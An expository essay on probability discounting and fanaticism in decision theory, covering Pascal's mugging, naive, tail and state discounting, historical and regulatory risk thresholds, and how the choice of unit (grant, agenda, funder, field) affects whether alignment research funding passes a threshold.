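# Probability-discounting thresholds in AI alignment funding: single grants and whole portfolios

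## What it means to ignore a small probability

Probability discounting is the view in decision theory that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero when making decisions. It is also called Nicolausian discounting or the de minimis principle. Every version needs a threshold probability below which one ignores a possibility.

The idea matters to donors, such as funders of alignment research, who spend money on outcomes they are very unlikely to affect. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Much of the case for funding it rests on the fear that a powerful system with the wrong aims could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. A single grant, which might pay one researcher for a year, has only a tiny chance of determining whether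 that happens, but all such grants together may have a substantial chance. Whether someone who ignores small probabilities should fund this work therefore depends on where she sets her threshold and whether she applies it to each grant or to all of them together.

### Expected value and fanaticism

The standard rule for choosing under risk is to take the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in her introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, compares two charities:

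- Charity A saves one person for certain: 1 × 1 = 1 life.
- Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives.

Many people can accept that Charity B comes out ten times better even though it will probably save nobody. But the same arithmetic applies at much longer odds. A charity with a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000 people also saves ten in expectation, and so does Kosonen's Charity Z, which has one chance in 10²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives. A donor who follows the rule lets one person die in order to fund Charity Z, and will almost certainly save nobody.

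A common defence of the rule appeals to the long run. Someone who made a thousand independent gifts to Charity B could expect about ten to succeed, and the chance that all would fail is only about 1 in 23,000. With Charity Z, the chance of having saved anyone would still be about one in 10¹⁴ after a trillion gifts. Kosonen (2022) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, that the long-run defence works only on certain assumptions about which gambles will come along.

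Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that any sure good is worse than a tiny chance of some sufficiently greater good. More exactly, for any probability *p* above zero and any finite value *u*, there is some value *U* so large that a chance *p* of *U*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *u* for certain. *U* is chosen after *p*, so however small *p* is, some *U* is large enough to make up for it. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be must accept this view, because any *U* greater than *u*/*p* will do.

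Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for the view, opening with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager. In a shortened version from a *Summary* of the paper, a donor has $2,000 and can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund positronium research, which has a non-zero chance of creating astronomically many blissful lives in the far future. The research has the higher expected value.

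Most people meet the problem through a more fanciful case, Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote up in 2009 from earlier discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. A stranger tells Pascal that he is an Operator from the Seventh Dimension and that, for ten livres, he will use magic to give Pascal a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But even if he gives him only a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, which is well worth ten livres. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the stranger can raise his offer. As long as the estimate stays above zero and the value of rewards has no upper limit, some offer will be large enough to make paying worthwhile in expectation.

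If Pascal gives the stranger's claim probability zero and revises his beliefs in the standard Bayesian way, no evidence can ever persuade him. Yet, as Kosonen notes, a visit to the Seventh Dimension ought to move him at least a little. Pascal could instead reply that the probability falls faster than the promised reward grows, so that bigger promises are worth less. That may well be right for strangers who claim magic powers. It helps much less when the small probability comes from an ordinary estimate, such as the chance of an asteroid strike, and does not shrink just because more is at stake.

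Discounting is a different kind of reply. Pascal still believes there is one chance in a quadrillion, but he ignores it when he decides what to do. Other philosophers prefer to cap how much value any outcome can have. However, Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unpalatable features. Fanaticism, which they call recklessness, is one of them, so a theory that avoids it must have at least one of the other two.

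### Three ways to discount

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed discounting in the early eighteenth century, in response to what is now called the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of flips. One flip contributes ½ × $2 to the expected value, two flips contribute ¼ × $4, and so on, so every possible length of game adds $1. The expected winnings are infinite, yet Bernoulli thought that no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play. If the player ignores any outcome with a probability below one in a thousand, a game of exactly ten flips is excluded because its probability is 1 in 1,024, and so are all longer games. The remaining outcomes are worth about $9.

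Proposed thresholds run from about one in 10,000 down to one in two quadrillion. Anyone who picks a threshold must also say what the small probability is a probability *of*. Kosonen illustrates this with a pair of prospects, which can be pictured as lottery tickets. A machine draws a whole number from 1 to 100. Ticket A pays $10 on the numbers 1 to 50, $100 on 51 and nothing on the rest. Ticket B is identical except that 50 pays $100 instead of $10. B is the better ticket, since it never pays less than A and pays more on one number. Without discounting, A is worth $6.00 and B $6.90. To keep the arithmetic simple, the threshold here is 3%, far higher than anyone would defend.

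Naive discounting means ignoring each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold, then scaling up the remaining probabilities so they add to one. The $100 prize has a 1% chance on ticket A and a 2% chance on ticket B, so a naive discounter ignores it on both. Ticket A keeps a 50% chance of $10 out of the remaining 99%, making it worth $5.05 to her. Ticket B keeps a 49% chance of $10 out of 98%, making it worth $5.00. She therefore buys A, the worse ticket. She values B less because raising the prize on number 50 moved that number into the group she ignores.

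Tail discounting, which Kosonen takes from Beckstead and Thomas, orders the outcomes from worst to best and then removes a threshold's worth of probability from each end. On ticket B, the top 3% consists of the whole $100 prize and 1% from the $10 outcomes, while the bottom 3% is all blanks. That leaves a 48% chance of $10 out of the remaining 94%, for an expected value of $5.11. On ticket A, the top 3% consists of the $100 prize and 2% from the $10 outcomes, which leaves the same 48% out of 94%. The tickets therefore tie, and Kosonen's version breaks the tie by comparing their full expected values, which favours B.

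State discounting means ignoring improbable states of the world, where a state determines what each available option would yield. These two tickets give four states: the machine draws 1 to 49, 50, 51, or a higher number. The second and third have a 1% chance each, so the state discounter ignores them. In the remaining two, the tickets pay the same, $5.00 on average, and the tie-break again favours B.

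| Method | Ticket A | Ticket B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | $6.00 | $6.90 | B |
| Naive discounting | $5.05 | $5.00 | A |
| Tail discounting | $5.11 | $5.11 | B, on the tie-break |
| State discounting | $5.00 | $5.00 | B, on the tie-break |

State discounting handles this case well, but its variants, which divide up the states differently, lead to their own contradictions in other cases.

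### When every outcome is improbable

Naive discounting has a worse defect than misranking two tickets. Its verdicts depend on how finely the outcomes are described, and a fine enough description can lead it to ignore every outcome. In *How to discount small probabilities*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) imagines a game in which a machine picks a whole number at random between −1 and some large number *N*, and the player receives that many dollars. If *N* is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results. One costs the player a dollar, one pays nothing, and the other 998 pay her something, so on average she wins $498.50. Yet each result has a probability of only 0.1%. If the threshold is 0.4%, a naive discounter who applies her rule to every result ignores them all and has no basis for valuing the game.

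She might say that she meant to discard improbable results only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. Pruss replies that this leaves the rule badly underdetermined, because she has not said whether to start with the losses, the biggest prizes or somewhere in the middle. The choice changes the answer by a few dollars in this game, but in Pascal's mugging it would determine whether to pay.

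Another repair is to pool similar outcomes first. Kosonen considers counting two outcomes as the same when they are equally good, but this doesn't help Pruss's player, because all her results differ in value. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, suggests merging neighbouring payoffs until each group is probable enough to count. This works for Pruss's game, but only if the player already knows how wide to make the groups. Bands of ten numbers have a 1% chance each and survive the threshold of 0.4%. Bands of three have a 0.3% chance each, so she would again ignore every outcome.

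The same thing happens with catastrophes. Suppose the chance that AI causes one in the next hundred years is 1 in 1,000. Spread evenly over the century, the chance that it does so in any particular hour is below 1 in 870 million. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would take the risk seriously over the whole century but ignore it if she considered each hour separately. Pooling outcomes of equal value does not help, because an extinction that comes a day later gives people one more day of life and so has a slightly different value. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that ignoring a high overall risk on such grounds would be mad, and that it is hard to see how a naive discounter can avoid it.

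Tail discounting avoids this problem because it depends on how outcomes are ranked, not on how they are labelled. Splitting an outcome into finer parts leaves those parts in the same place in the ranking from worst to best, so the method still removes the same portions from the ends. Pruss's own proposal is similar, but he splits the threshold between the two ends and replaces the extreme results with the nearest remaining value instead of deleting them. In the game above, the results −1 and 0 both become 1, while 997 and 998 both become 996. The average is still $498.50, and nobody has to choose a band width.

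A tail discounter ignores only the extremes of the ranking, and Kosonen argues that human extinction in the near future is probably not at an extreme. There is a fair chance of a future better than extinction, and also of one that is worse, such as one in which human and animal suffering outweighs everything good. Extinction then falls in the middle, so it counts even if its probability is tiny. Likewise, if Pascal already believes he has a decent chance of going to heaven, a thousand quadrillion happy days is no longer an extreme outcome for him, and he may have to pay the mugger. Kosonen describes a variant that avoids this by ranking the gains and losses an act would bring compared with doing nothing.

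Tail discounting can also lead someone to pay to commit to a gamble she would later refuse, which Kosonen counts heavily against it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 with a 98% chance and otherwise sends its holder to a second stage, where she can walk away with nothing or toss a coin to win $1 or lose $1,000,000. At the second stage, the loss has a 50% probability if she tosses, so a tail discounter walks away, as any sane person would. Seen from the start, however, the toss adds only a 1% chance of the loss. If her threshold is 1%, she ignores that chance, values the ticket with the toss at $1.00 and the ticket without it at about $0.99, and will pay a small fee to commit herself to the toss in advance, however large the loss.

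### The chance of success and the chance of making a difference

People who argue about whether alignment research is a long shot often have different probabilities in mind. One is the success probability, the chance that a project achieves its own technical aim. Another is the difference-making probability, the chance that a catastrophe happens without the grant but not with it. The difference-making probability can be many orders of magnitude lower than the success probability.

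Suppose a grant funds researchers who have a 1 in 10 chance of building a tool that detects when an AI system is deceiving its users. For the grant to prevent a catastrophe, four other things must also be true: nobody else would have built an equivalent tool in time (1 in 10), the company with the dangerous system uses the tool (1 in 10), a catastrophe is on the way (1 in 1,000, which Kosonen uses as a very conservative figure for the next hundred years), and the tool is what stops it (1 in 100). Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold, and all of them except Kosonen's are invented. Multiplied together, they give a 1 in 100 million chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe. With the philosopher Toby Ord's much higher estimate of the danger from AI, 1 in 10 over the century, the chance would be 1 in a million.

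A grant-maker can be right that a project has good prospects even if a critic is also right that it will almost certainly not save the world. A 10% chance of technical success does not put the grant above a threshold that applies to the chance of making a difference.

The choice among the three methods matters a great deal here. In the example, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 without the grant, and the grant lowers it by 1 in 100 million. A naive discounter who groups all AI catastrophes together and has a threshold of 1 in 10,000 does not ignore a risk of that size, so she counts the grant's small reduction at practically its full weight. A state discounter first divides the world into three states, one in which the catastrophe happens whatever the funder does, one in which it never happens, and one in which the grant decides the matter. He ignores the third state because its probability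 is only 1 in 100 million, and the grant then looks no better than doing nothing except as a tie-breaker. In the interview, Kosonen considers three ways of using probability discounting to argue against giving priority to the far future. She calls the one built on this reasoning the strongest but goes on to reject it.

### Grant, agenda, funder, field

The difference-making probability depends on the unit of evaluation, meaning the thing to which one applies the threshold. This could be a single grant, an agenda, a funder's portfolio or the whole field. An agenda is a group of research projects that use the same approach and share its main assumptions. A portfolio is everything that one donor or foundation pays for, and the field is all alignment research, whoever pays for it. A donor with $10,000 decides about one grant and has no control over the field, which is a reason to evaluate the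 single grant. But Pruss suggests applying his trimming to whole policies instead of single decisions, so that small chances that come up often enough will not all be trimmed away.

The choice of unit can reverse a verdict on research even when the evidence is unchanged. Kosonen puts the reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of spending on AI safety, and at 1 in 10 billion for a donation of $10,000. Both figures assume that the risk falls in proportion to spending. On that assumption, an agenda that costs $20 million has a difference-making probability of 1 in 5 million, and a funder who spends $200 million has one of 1 in 500,000. Someone who ignores every difference-making probability below one in a million would give nothing if she assessed the grant or the agenda, but the same research would pass her threshold if she assessed the funder or the field.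 The risk may not fall in proportion to spending, since projects that share an assumption all fail if it is false, and funding more of them then adds less than a proportional estimate suggests.

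## Thresholds in mortality tables, coin tosses and safety regulation

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed discounting small probabilities in a 1714 letter to the mathematician Pierre de Montmort, but he never settled how small they had to be. By 1728 he thought the threshold was impossible to determine, pointing out that nobody has much more reason to treat a chance of 1 in 100 as zero than a chance of 1 in 99. His letters on the subject appear in English in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013).

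Bernoulli did work out the threshold implied by refusing to pay 20 coins to play the coin game. In the version he was then discussing, the prize starts at one coin and doubles with each extra toss, so the player can win 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 coins and so on. He supposed that a man of good sense refuses because he feels certain of winning less than 20 coins. Such a man must regard every prize of 32 coins or more as impossible, although the chance of winning one of them is 1/64 + 1/128 + 1/256 and so on, or 1/32 in total. If the man treats every probability of 1/32 or less as zero, he also ignores the prize of 16 coins, and the game is worth 2 coins to him. Bernoulli doubted that this reasoning was exact, and in 1732 he included the 16-coin prize and got 2½. In both calculations he inferred the threshold from the refusal, so he could not also use it as an independent reason for refusing.

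His correspondent Gabriel Cramer thought people refuse because extra money matters less and less to someone who already has a fortune. He considered this explanation more practical because he could ask himself how much wealth would satisfy him, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

### Death rates and runs of tails

The French naturalist Buffon looked for that point in mortality tables. In his day, a 56-year-old man had about 1 chance in 10,180 of dying within the next 24 hours. Buffon thought reasonable people ignore a risk of this size, so he set his threshold at 1 in 10,000. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer, 2010), a survey of three centuries of writing on the coin game, reports that he set a higher threshold, 1 in 1,000, for chances of winning or losing money. He reasoned that people fear death far more than they fear or hope for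 anything else. To check what the coin game was worth, he had a child play it 2,048 times. The average prize was 4.9 ducats, and he concluded that about five ducats was a fair price. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli approved of Buffon's idea but wanted a more cautious threshold of 1 in 100,000.

The mathematician Condorcet also used death rates, but he arrived at 1 in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this was the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's. Condorcet thought nobody would worry about this difference. He may not have meant the figure as a general rule, since Neugebauer counts him among the critics of treating small probabilities as zero.

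Buffon's figure is a person's whole risk of dying that day, whereas Condorcet's is the difference between two risks. Someone deciding whether to fund a grant wants to know how much it would change a risk, so Condorcet's figure is the closer precedent. Both figures cover a single day. A man who faced Buffon's risk every day for a year would have about a 1 in 28 chance of dying during that year, which is high enough to justify precautions such as making a will. People may ignore the daily risk because they can do nothing about it, and it is doubtful that they ignore it because it is small. A man of 56 who could remove the risk by taking a cheap pill might well do so.

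The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests the lowest of the modern thresholds, which Kosonen reports as 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 51 times in a row. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Monton regards the threshold as "subjective within reason", meaning that no single number is right for everybody.

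Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times higher than Monton's. A grant with a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe would fall far below Buffon's threshold and far above Monton's, so whether a funder makes the grant could depend on which threshold it uses.

Some of the other historical thresholds had a different purpose. The mathematician Émile Borel called events impossible on the human scale if their probability was below 1 in a million, on the terrestrial scale below 1 in 10¹⁵, and on the cosmic scale below 1 in 10⁵⁰. He meant that such events do not happen. Monton's claim is weaker, because he accepts that an event might happen but still leaves it out of his decision. The mathematician d'Alembert, considering only the coin game, thought that nobody would risk much money on a 1 in 128 chance, however large the prize.

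Neugebauer also offered people versions of the coin game with different maximum lengths and recorded how much they would pay to play. They would pay no more for versions that allowed more than six tails in a row, and he concluded that people neglect outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. This is evidence about how people treat modest sums of money, but it would be a poor guide to which probabilities they should ignore, since hardly anyone would consider a 1 in 64 chance of death negligible.

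Kosonen raises a difficulty for every number on the list. Suppose a donor's threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion and she sets no upper limit on value. She will then give up any sure good, however large, for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something sufficiently better. That seems no more sensible than doing the same at slightly longer odds, which her threshold rules out. A much higher threshold would block more of these trades, but one as high as Buffon's would also exclude ordinary precautions, such as wearing a seat belt on one short drive. Kosonen suggests that a vague threshold might reduce the problem somewhat.

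### One in a million, per person and per source

Nicolaus's uncle Jacob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix how much certainty a judge needs, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1000. Regulators in the United States have set similar thresholds for small risks, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler surveys them in *Why De Minimis?* (2007). Most limit incremental risk, which is the amount that exposure adds to a person's existing risk. If exposure to a toxin raises Jim's chance of getting cancer from 1% to 1.01%, the incremental risk is 1 in 10,000.

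The best-known cut-off is an incremental cancer risk of one in a million, but the agencies apply their limits to different people, sources and periods. Adler gives these examples, as the rules stood in 2007:

| Agency | Source of the risk | Person at risk | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One carcinogenic air pollutant from one industrial category | The most exposed person | 1 in 1 million per lifetime |
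| EPA | One inactive waste site | Someone with the highest exposure that is reasonable to expect | 1 in 1 million per lifetime |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | One carcinogenic food additive | A consumer at the 90th percentile | 1 in 1 million per lifetime |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | One workplace carcinogen | A worker with a full working life of exposure | Substantially below 1 in 1,000 per lifetime |
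| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reactor accidents at one plant | An average person nearby | 1 in 2 million per year, for prompt death |

The thresholds also have different consequences. A waste site below the cut-off does not have to be cleaned up, while EPA must consider stricter emission standards for an air pollutant above it. The NRC uses its number as a safety goal for licensing and regulating reactors.

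The NRC's cut-off is an annual risk and EPA's is a lifetime risk, so the NRC's is less strict even though its number is smaller. Over 70 years, a risk of 1 in 2 million a year adds up to about 1 in 29,000, which is 35 times EPA's figure. The cut-offs also cover different outcomes, deaths soon after an accident for the NRC and cancer for EPA.

Some of the cut-offs Adler describes are large by philosophers' standards. The Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold back the 100-year flood, the level a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year. Its engineers then ignore larger floods, although the chance of at least one over 30 years is about 26%. In other cases the agencies give no probability. To license a food additive that does not cause cancer, the FDA typically takes the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divides it by 100. Regulators feel reasonably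 certain that the resulting dose is harmless, but nobody has calculated the remaining risk.

The NRC allowed a nuclear plant to add no more than a tenth of one percent to the risk of prompt death that people already face from other accidents. Buffon also based his threshold on a danger that people live with. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith reports the usual objections to thresholds of this kind, which are that background risk varies by place and over time, and that people do not always ignore it. If men of 56 became less likely to die on a given day, Buffon's reasoning would give a lower threshold, although nothing about small probabilities would have changed.

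A cut-off for each source does not limit the total risk. Suppose a person is exposed to 1,000 sources, each giving her a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. If the risks are independent, her chance of getting cancer from at least one is very nearly 1 in 1,000. That is around the level at which OSHA would consider regulating a single workplace carcinogen, yet every source meets the one-in-a-million cut-off. The total would usually be lower than this, because many sources fall well below the cut-off and the person most exposed to one factory's emissions will rarely be the person most exposed to a thousand others. But an agency that looks at only one source at a time will not find out how close anyone comes to that total. To limit the total, it would have to track combined exposures or set each cut-off so low that the likely number of sources could not add up to much.

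Risks also add up across people. If 200 million people each ran a one-in-a-million risk of cancer from the same additive, we would expect about 200 of them to get cancer from it. Kosonen gives the example of someone firing a gun into the air during a crowded celebration. Each person in the crowd enjoys a few seconds of excitement and has only a negligible chance of being hit. If they ignore that chance, each judges that the shot makes her better off, but the bullet will very probably hit somebody. A regulator who checks the risk to one person at a time can make the same mistake.

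### Whether a cut-off can be justified

Adler argues that a perfectly rational and conscientious official would have no use for these cut-offs. His argument is simplest for an official who wants to maximise expected welfare. Let *P* be the probability of some outcome, such as a flood, under a given policy. The expected welfare of the policy is then

*P* × (expected welfare if the flood happens) + (1 − *P*) × (expected welfare if it does not).

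As *P* gets smaller, the flood counts for less, but its weight never suddenly drops to zero. Any rule that ignores the flood below some value of *P* will sometimes select a worse policy. This argument will not persuade Monton, because it assumes that rational people maximise an expected value, which he denies. Adler defends the assumption only by saying that consequentialists have no serious rival to it.

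Adler's argument from rights does not depend on that assumption. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette with another person for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If the bomb goes off, the player has surely wronged the victim, although the risk was well below every cut-off in the table. One could say this case is special because the player imposed the risk on purpose, so Adler adds a case of pollution. A factory uses a process that causes ten more deaths a year than a cleaner one and saves $70 million a year. At $6 million a death, the deaths cost $60 million. Anyone who believes in a right not to be killed will say that a benefit only slightly larger than the cost cannot justify them. Dividing these figures by 100 gives one extra death every ten years and savings of $700,000 a year. The highest risk to any individual falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million,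 but the benefit is no larger relative to the harm. If the process was wrong before, it is still wrong, yet a one-in-a-million cut-off could exempt it.

Adler thinks the best defence of cut-offs is that officials have limited time, and a quick check can spare them a long analysis of a trivial risk. But he says nobody has a good method for telling which shortcuts are worth taking. An official could find out whether a shortcut would lead to a worse choice in a particular case only by doing the full analysis it was meant to avoid. The shortcut can also fail badly if the outcomes it excludes are likely when combined and differ in value from those that remain.

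Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the de minimis principle*, reject any threshold in a theory of how people should decide. They argue that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they should not ignore, even the certain death of a person, or require more information and reasoning power than ordinary people have.

A naive discounter could ignore a certain death if she distinguished enough improbable ways of dying, for the same reason that she could ignore every result in Pruss's game. She can avoid this by adding up their probabilities before she applies the threshold. But then she has to know about every way of dying, including the least likely, and the threshold no longer saves her any work.

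A tail discounter would still count the death, because every outcome in her ranking includes it. However, she has to rank all the outcomes and know their probabilities before she can tell which ones to remove, so her method is no easier to use. This is a serious objection if she wants a threshold to save time, but a weaker one if she wants to avoid fanaticism, because maximising expected value is at least as demanding. Adler himself says that no human brain could carry out the full calculation.

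### Ignoring what is abnormal

Smith defends ignoring small risks, but he thinks improbability is the wrong test for which ones to ignore. Many people would drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. They would not get the painkillers by pointing a revolver at an innocent person and pulling the trigger, even if they had picked the gun at random from a huge collection in which only one chamber of one revolver was loaded. With enough revolvers, the shot is less likely to kill than the drive, so someone who ignores the risk of the drive because it is improbable would also have to ignore the risk of the shot.

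Smith's explanation is that a death on the drive would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. The loaded chamber coming up would need no special explanation, because it could come up as easily as any other. An event can therefore be rare without being abnormal. A poker player who loses with three of a kind has been unlucky, but nothing has interfered with the normal course of events. A bus journey that takes far longer than usual does need explaining, perhaps by a breakdown or roadworks.

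In Smith's theory, each outcome has a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for outcomes that need no special explanation. A person may ignore every outcome above a chosen degree. She then weights the remaining outcomes by their probability, as a naive discounter would. Smith does not require anyone to ignore the abnormal outcomes, and in later work he also permits people to maximise ordinary expected value.

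The outcome "*X* or *Y*" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, because explaining either one is enough. Smith uses this rule, which probabilities do not follow, to handle outcomes that are described in fine detail. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 houses has asbestos in its walls, half of them the blue kind and half the brown. A householder drilling into a wall has a 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing each kind. If she ignores every outcome with a probability below 1 in 15,000, she ignores both blue and brown asbestos, although she would have counted "asbestos" as a single outcome. This cannot happen on Smith's theory, because if asbestos is normal enough to count, at least one of the two kinds is too.

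Under the same rule, no one may ignore a ticket in a fair lottery. Some ticket has to win, so "one of the tickets wins" has degree 0. If all the tickets are equally normal, each must also have degree 0, however many there are. This explains why one may not ignore the loaded revolver, but it also limits how far the theory can prevent fanaticism. Fair coins seem to work like fair lotteries, since 51 tails in a row need no more explanation than any other sequence of 51 tosses. In that case, no one may ignore the rare, enormous prizes in the coin game that led Bernoulli to propose discounting. The theory handles Pascal's mugger better, because a stranger with magic powers would need a great deal of explanation.

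Lundgren and Stefánsson replied with three objections, which Smith answers in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. One is that the theory can permit a choice that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Suppose one action yields 1 unit of value whatever happens, and another yields 1 unit except in a very abnormal situation, where it yields −1. Someone who ignores that situation has no reason to prefer the safer action. Smith says this person could break the tie by comparing ordinary expected values, which would always favour the safer action. Every version of discounting needs an answer to this objection, and the tie-break works here because the person ignores the same situations for both actions.

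They also object that the theory lets people ignore risks that they could cheaply reduce. Diabetes and an underactive thyroid are abnormal conditions, but doctors can treat both effectively. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once a patient has symptoms, her not having the condition would need explaining, so she may no longer be entitled to ignore it. Early Lyme disease is harder for him because it may cause no symptoms. He thinks that someone with no sign of a tick bite may reasonably ignore the disease when booking a holiday. That seems right, but it is less clear that a health service could reason in the same way when deciding whether to offer a cheap screening test.

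The remaining objection is that some outcomes are too severe to ignore. Lundgren and Stefánsson say that people should not ignore the possibility that building materials give off a lot of radon, a radioactive gas, even though this is rare. Smith agrees about radon, since a high reading would need explaining if the materials had already passed thorough tests, but not merely because average levels are low. But he does not accept the wider principle that people should never ignore the most extreme risks. A shopper might have to choose between two grocery shops, one of them on a road near some diplomatic buildings. Driving there slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which might wreck urgent negotiations and lead to a nuclear war. If shoppers had to count that possibility, it could outweigh the prices and the distance. Smith's position is stronger, at least against anyone who wants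 to keep a threshold, because an exception for the most extreme outcomes would remove the threshold in the very cases for which philosophers proposed it.

Smith raises one problem that he does not solve. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, and the roof will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support, so a failure would be both improbable and abnormal. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the roof has about an 18% chance of falling. But under Smith's rule, the failure of at least one support is no less abnormal than the failure of a particular one. Someone who may ignore the risk of each support failing may therefore also ignore the risk of collapse, and could move in without considering it. Similarly, if it would be abnormal for any particular one of 1,000 chemicals to cause cancer, someone could ignore the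 risk that at least one of them does.

Smith replies that a probability threshold does no better, because one can divide the collapse into many improbable versions. This is true of naive discounting, the version he compares with his own. A tail discounter with a threshold of 1% would still count the collapse, because ignoring the bottom 1% of the ranking removes only a small part of an 18% chance of the worst outcome.

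## A seat belt worn on every trip

Small risks also add up when one person takes the same risk many times. Suppose that on each car trip a driver has a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash that would kill her without a seat belt but not with one. At two trips a day for 55 years, she makes about 40,000 trips, and the chance of at least one such crash is about 1 in 250. If she ignores risks below a threshold of 1 in 10,000, she would ignore the risk on a single trip, which is a thousandth of the threshold, but not the lifetime risk, which is 40 times the threshold.

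The belt takes two seconds to fasten. If a fatal crash would take 40 years from a driver's life, wearing the belt gains her about two minutes per trip in expectation, so she wears it if she maximises expected value. She gets the same answer over her whole life, when she weighs 22 hours of fastening belts against an expected 58 days of life. A driver who ignores the risk on each trip counts the two seconds but no benefit, so she leaves the belt off on all 40,000 trips, although she would gladly give up 22 hours to remove a 1 in 250 chance of death. Breaking ties by full expected value does not help her, because the two seconds mean there is no tie. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who excludes an improbable state is also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, so this driver would not go a minute out of her way to use a road with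 a hundredth of the danger.

### Judging the trips together

Monton and the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who thinks discounting is allowed but not required, both hold that a person should judge relevantly similar choices together. According to Kosonen, they were answering an objection from the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs about choices made over time. On their view, the driver should compare a policy of always wearing the belt with a policy of never wearing it. Always wearing it has a 1 in 250 chance of saving her life, so she counts that chance and wears the belt.

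Judging choices together can also stop her from taking long shots. In one of Kosonen's cases, the threshold is just under 1%, and a gambler can stake one cent on a 1% chance of winning $10. If she wins, she can stake the $10 on a 1% chance of $10,000, then the $10,000 on a 1% chance of $10 million, and so on. Each bet is favourable and no chance is small enough to ignore, so she takes every bet if she judges them one at a time. But her chance of winning three in a row is one in a million, and of winning ten in a row, 1 in 10²⁰. She would ignore either chance if it were offered as a single bet.

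A driver who decides at 18 to wear a seat belt on every trip still has to fasten it at 40. On any given morning, the belt averts only that morning's risk of 1 in 10 million, whatever she does on other days. The lifetime figure matters today only if today's choice influences later ones or she can adopt a plan and keep to it.

A commenter on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* thinks the influence of today's choice on later ones is enough to explain why a driver should wear a seat belt. If she talks herself out of the belt today with an argument that would work equally well tomorrow, she will probably use it again, so she should count the later risks as effects of today's reasoning. The commenter adds that this gives most people little reason to group their choices with those of strangers, whom they hardly influence. The post's author replied that a driver whose trips had no effect on one another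 would still never wear a belt if she judged each trip alone. That is true, and it shows that judging trips singly has a bad result, but it gives no reason to fasten the belt today to a driver who knows that today's choice will influence nothing else.

### The last trip

Decision theorists distinguish two ways of handling a series of choices. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out unless something unexpected happens. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want at each later choice and takes those predictions as given when she chooses now.

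A sophisticated driver who knows how many trips she will make never wears the belt. Once she has fewer than 1,000 trips left, their combined risk is below her threshold of 1 in 10,000, so she will leave the belt off for roughly the last 500 days. On the last trip when the remaining risk still exceeds her threshold, she foresees that she will not wear the belt on any later trip. Wearing it on this one would reduce her risk by only 1 in 10 million, so she leaves it off. The same reasoning applies to the trip before that, and so on back to the first.

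A resolute driver wears her seat belt even on the last of her 40,000 trips, because she planned to wear it on every one. But by then she has already survived the other 39,999. Suppose that on this last trip she gives a lift to someone who has never been in a car and never will be again. They both face the same risk, yet if the threshold applies to a lifetime of trips, the driver should wear a belt and the passenger need not.

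When another commenter asked about someone who drives only one mile in her life, the post's author accepted that wearing a belt might be fanatical for her. That is a fairly easy case to accept. By the author's figures, a mile carries a risk of about 1 in 500 million, so the belt would gain her about two and a half seconds of life for two seconds of trouble. The passenger is a harder case, because the belt would gain her two minutes of life.

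Real drivers seldom know which trip will be their last, and this helps somewhat. The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that reasoning backwards from the end does not start when many more choices may follow any given one. The driver can also allow for an uncertain number of trips when she evaluates a policy. If she is equally likely to make one trip or 40,000, always wearing the belt has about a 0.2% chance of saving her.

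### Which choices are similar

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use seat belts to defend acting on small probabilities. In *The case for strong longtermism*, they put the risk of death at about one in a million for every 500 miles driven or 35 miles cycled. Wearing a belt or a helmet against such a risk does not seem fanatical, and they think people's chances of affecting the far future are well above one in a million.

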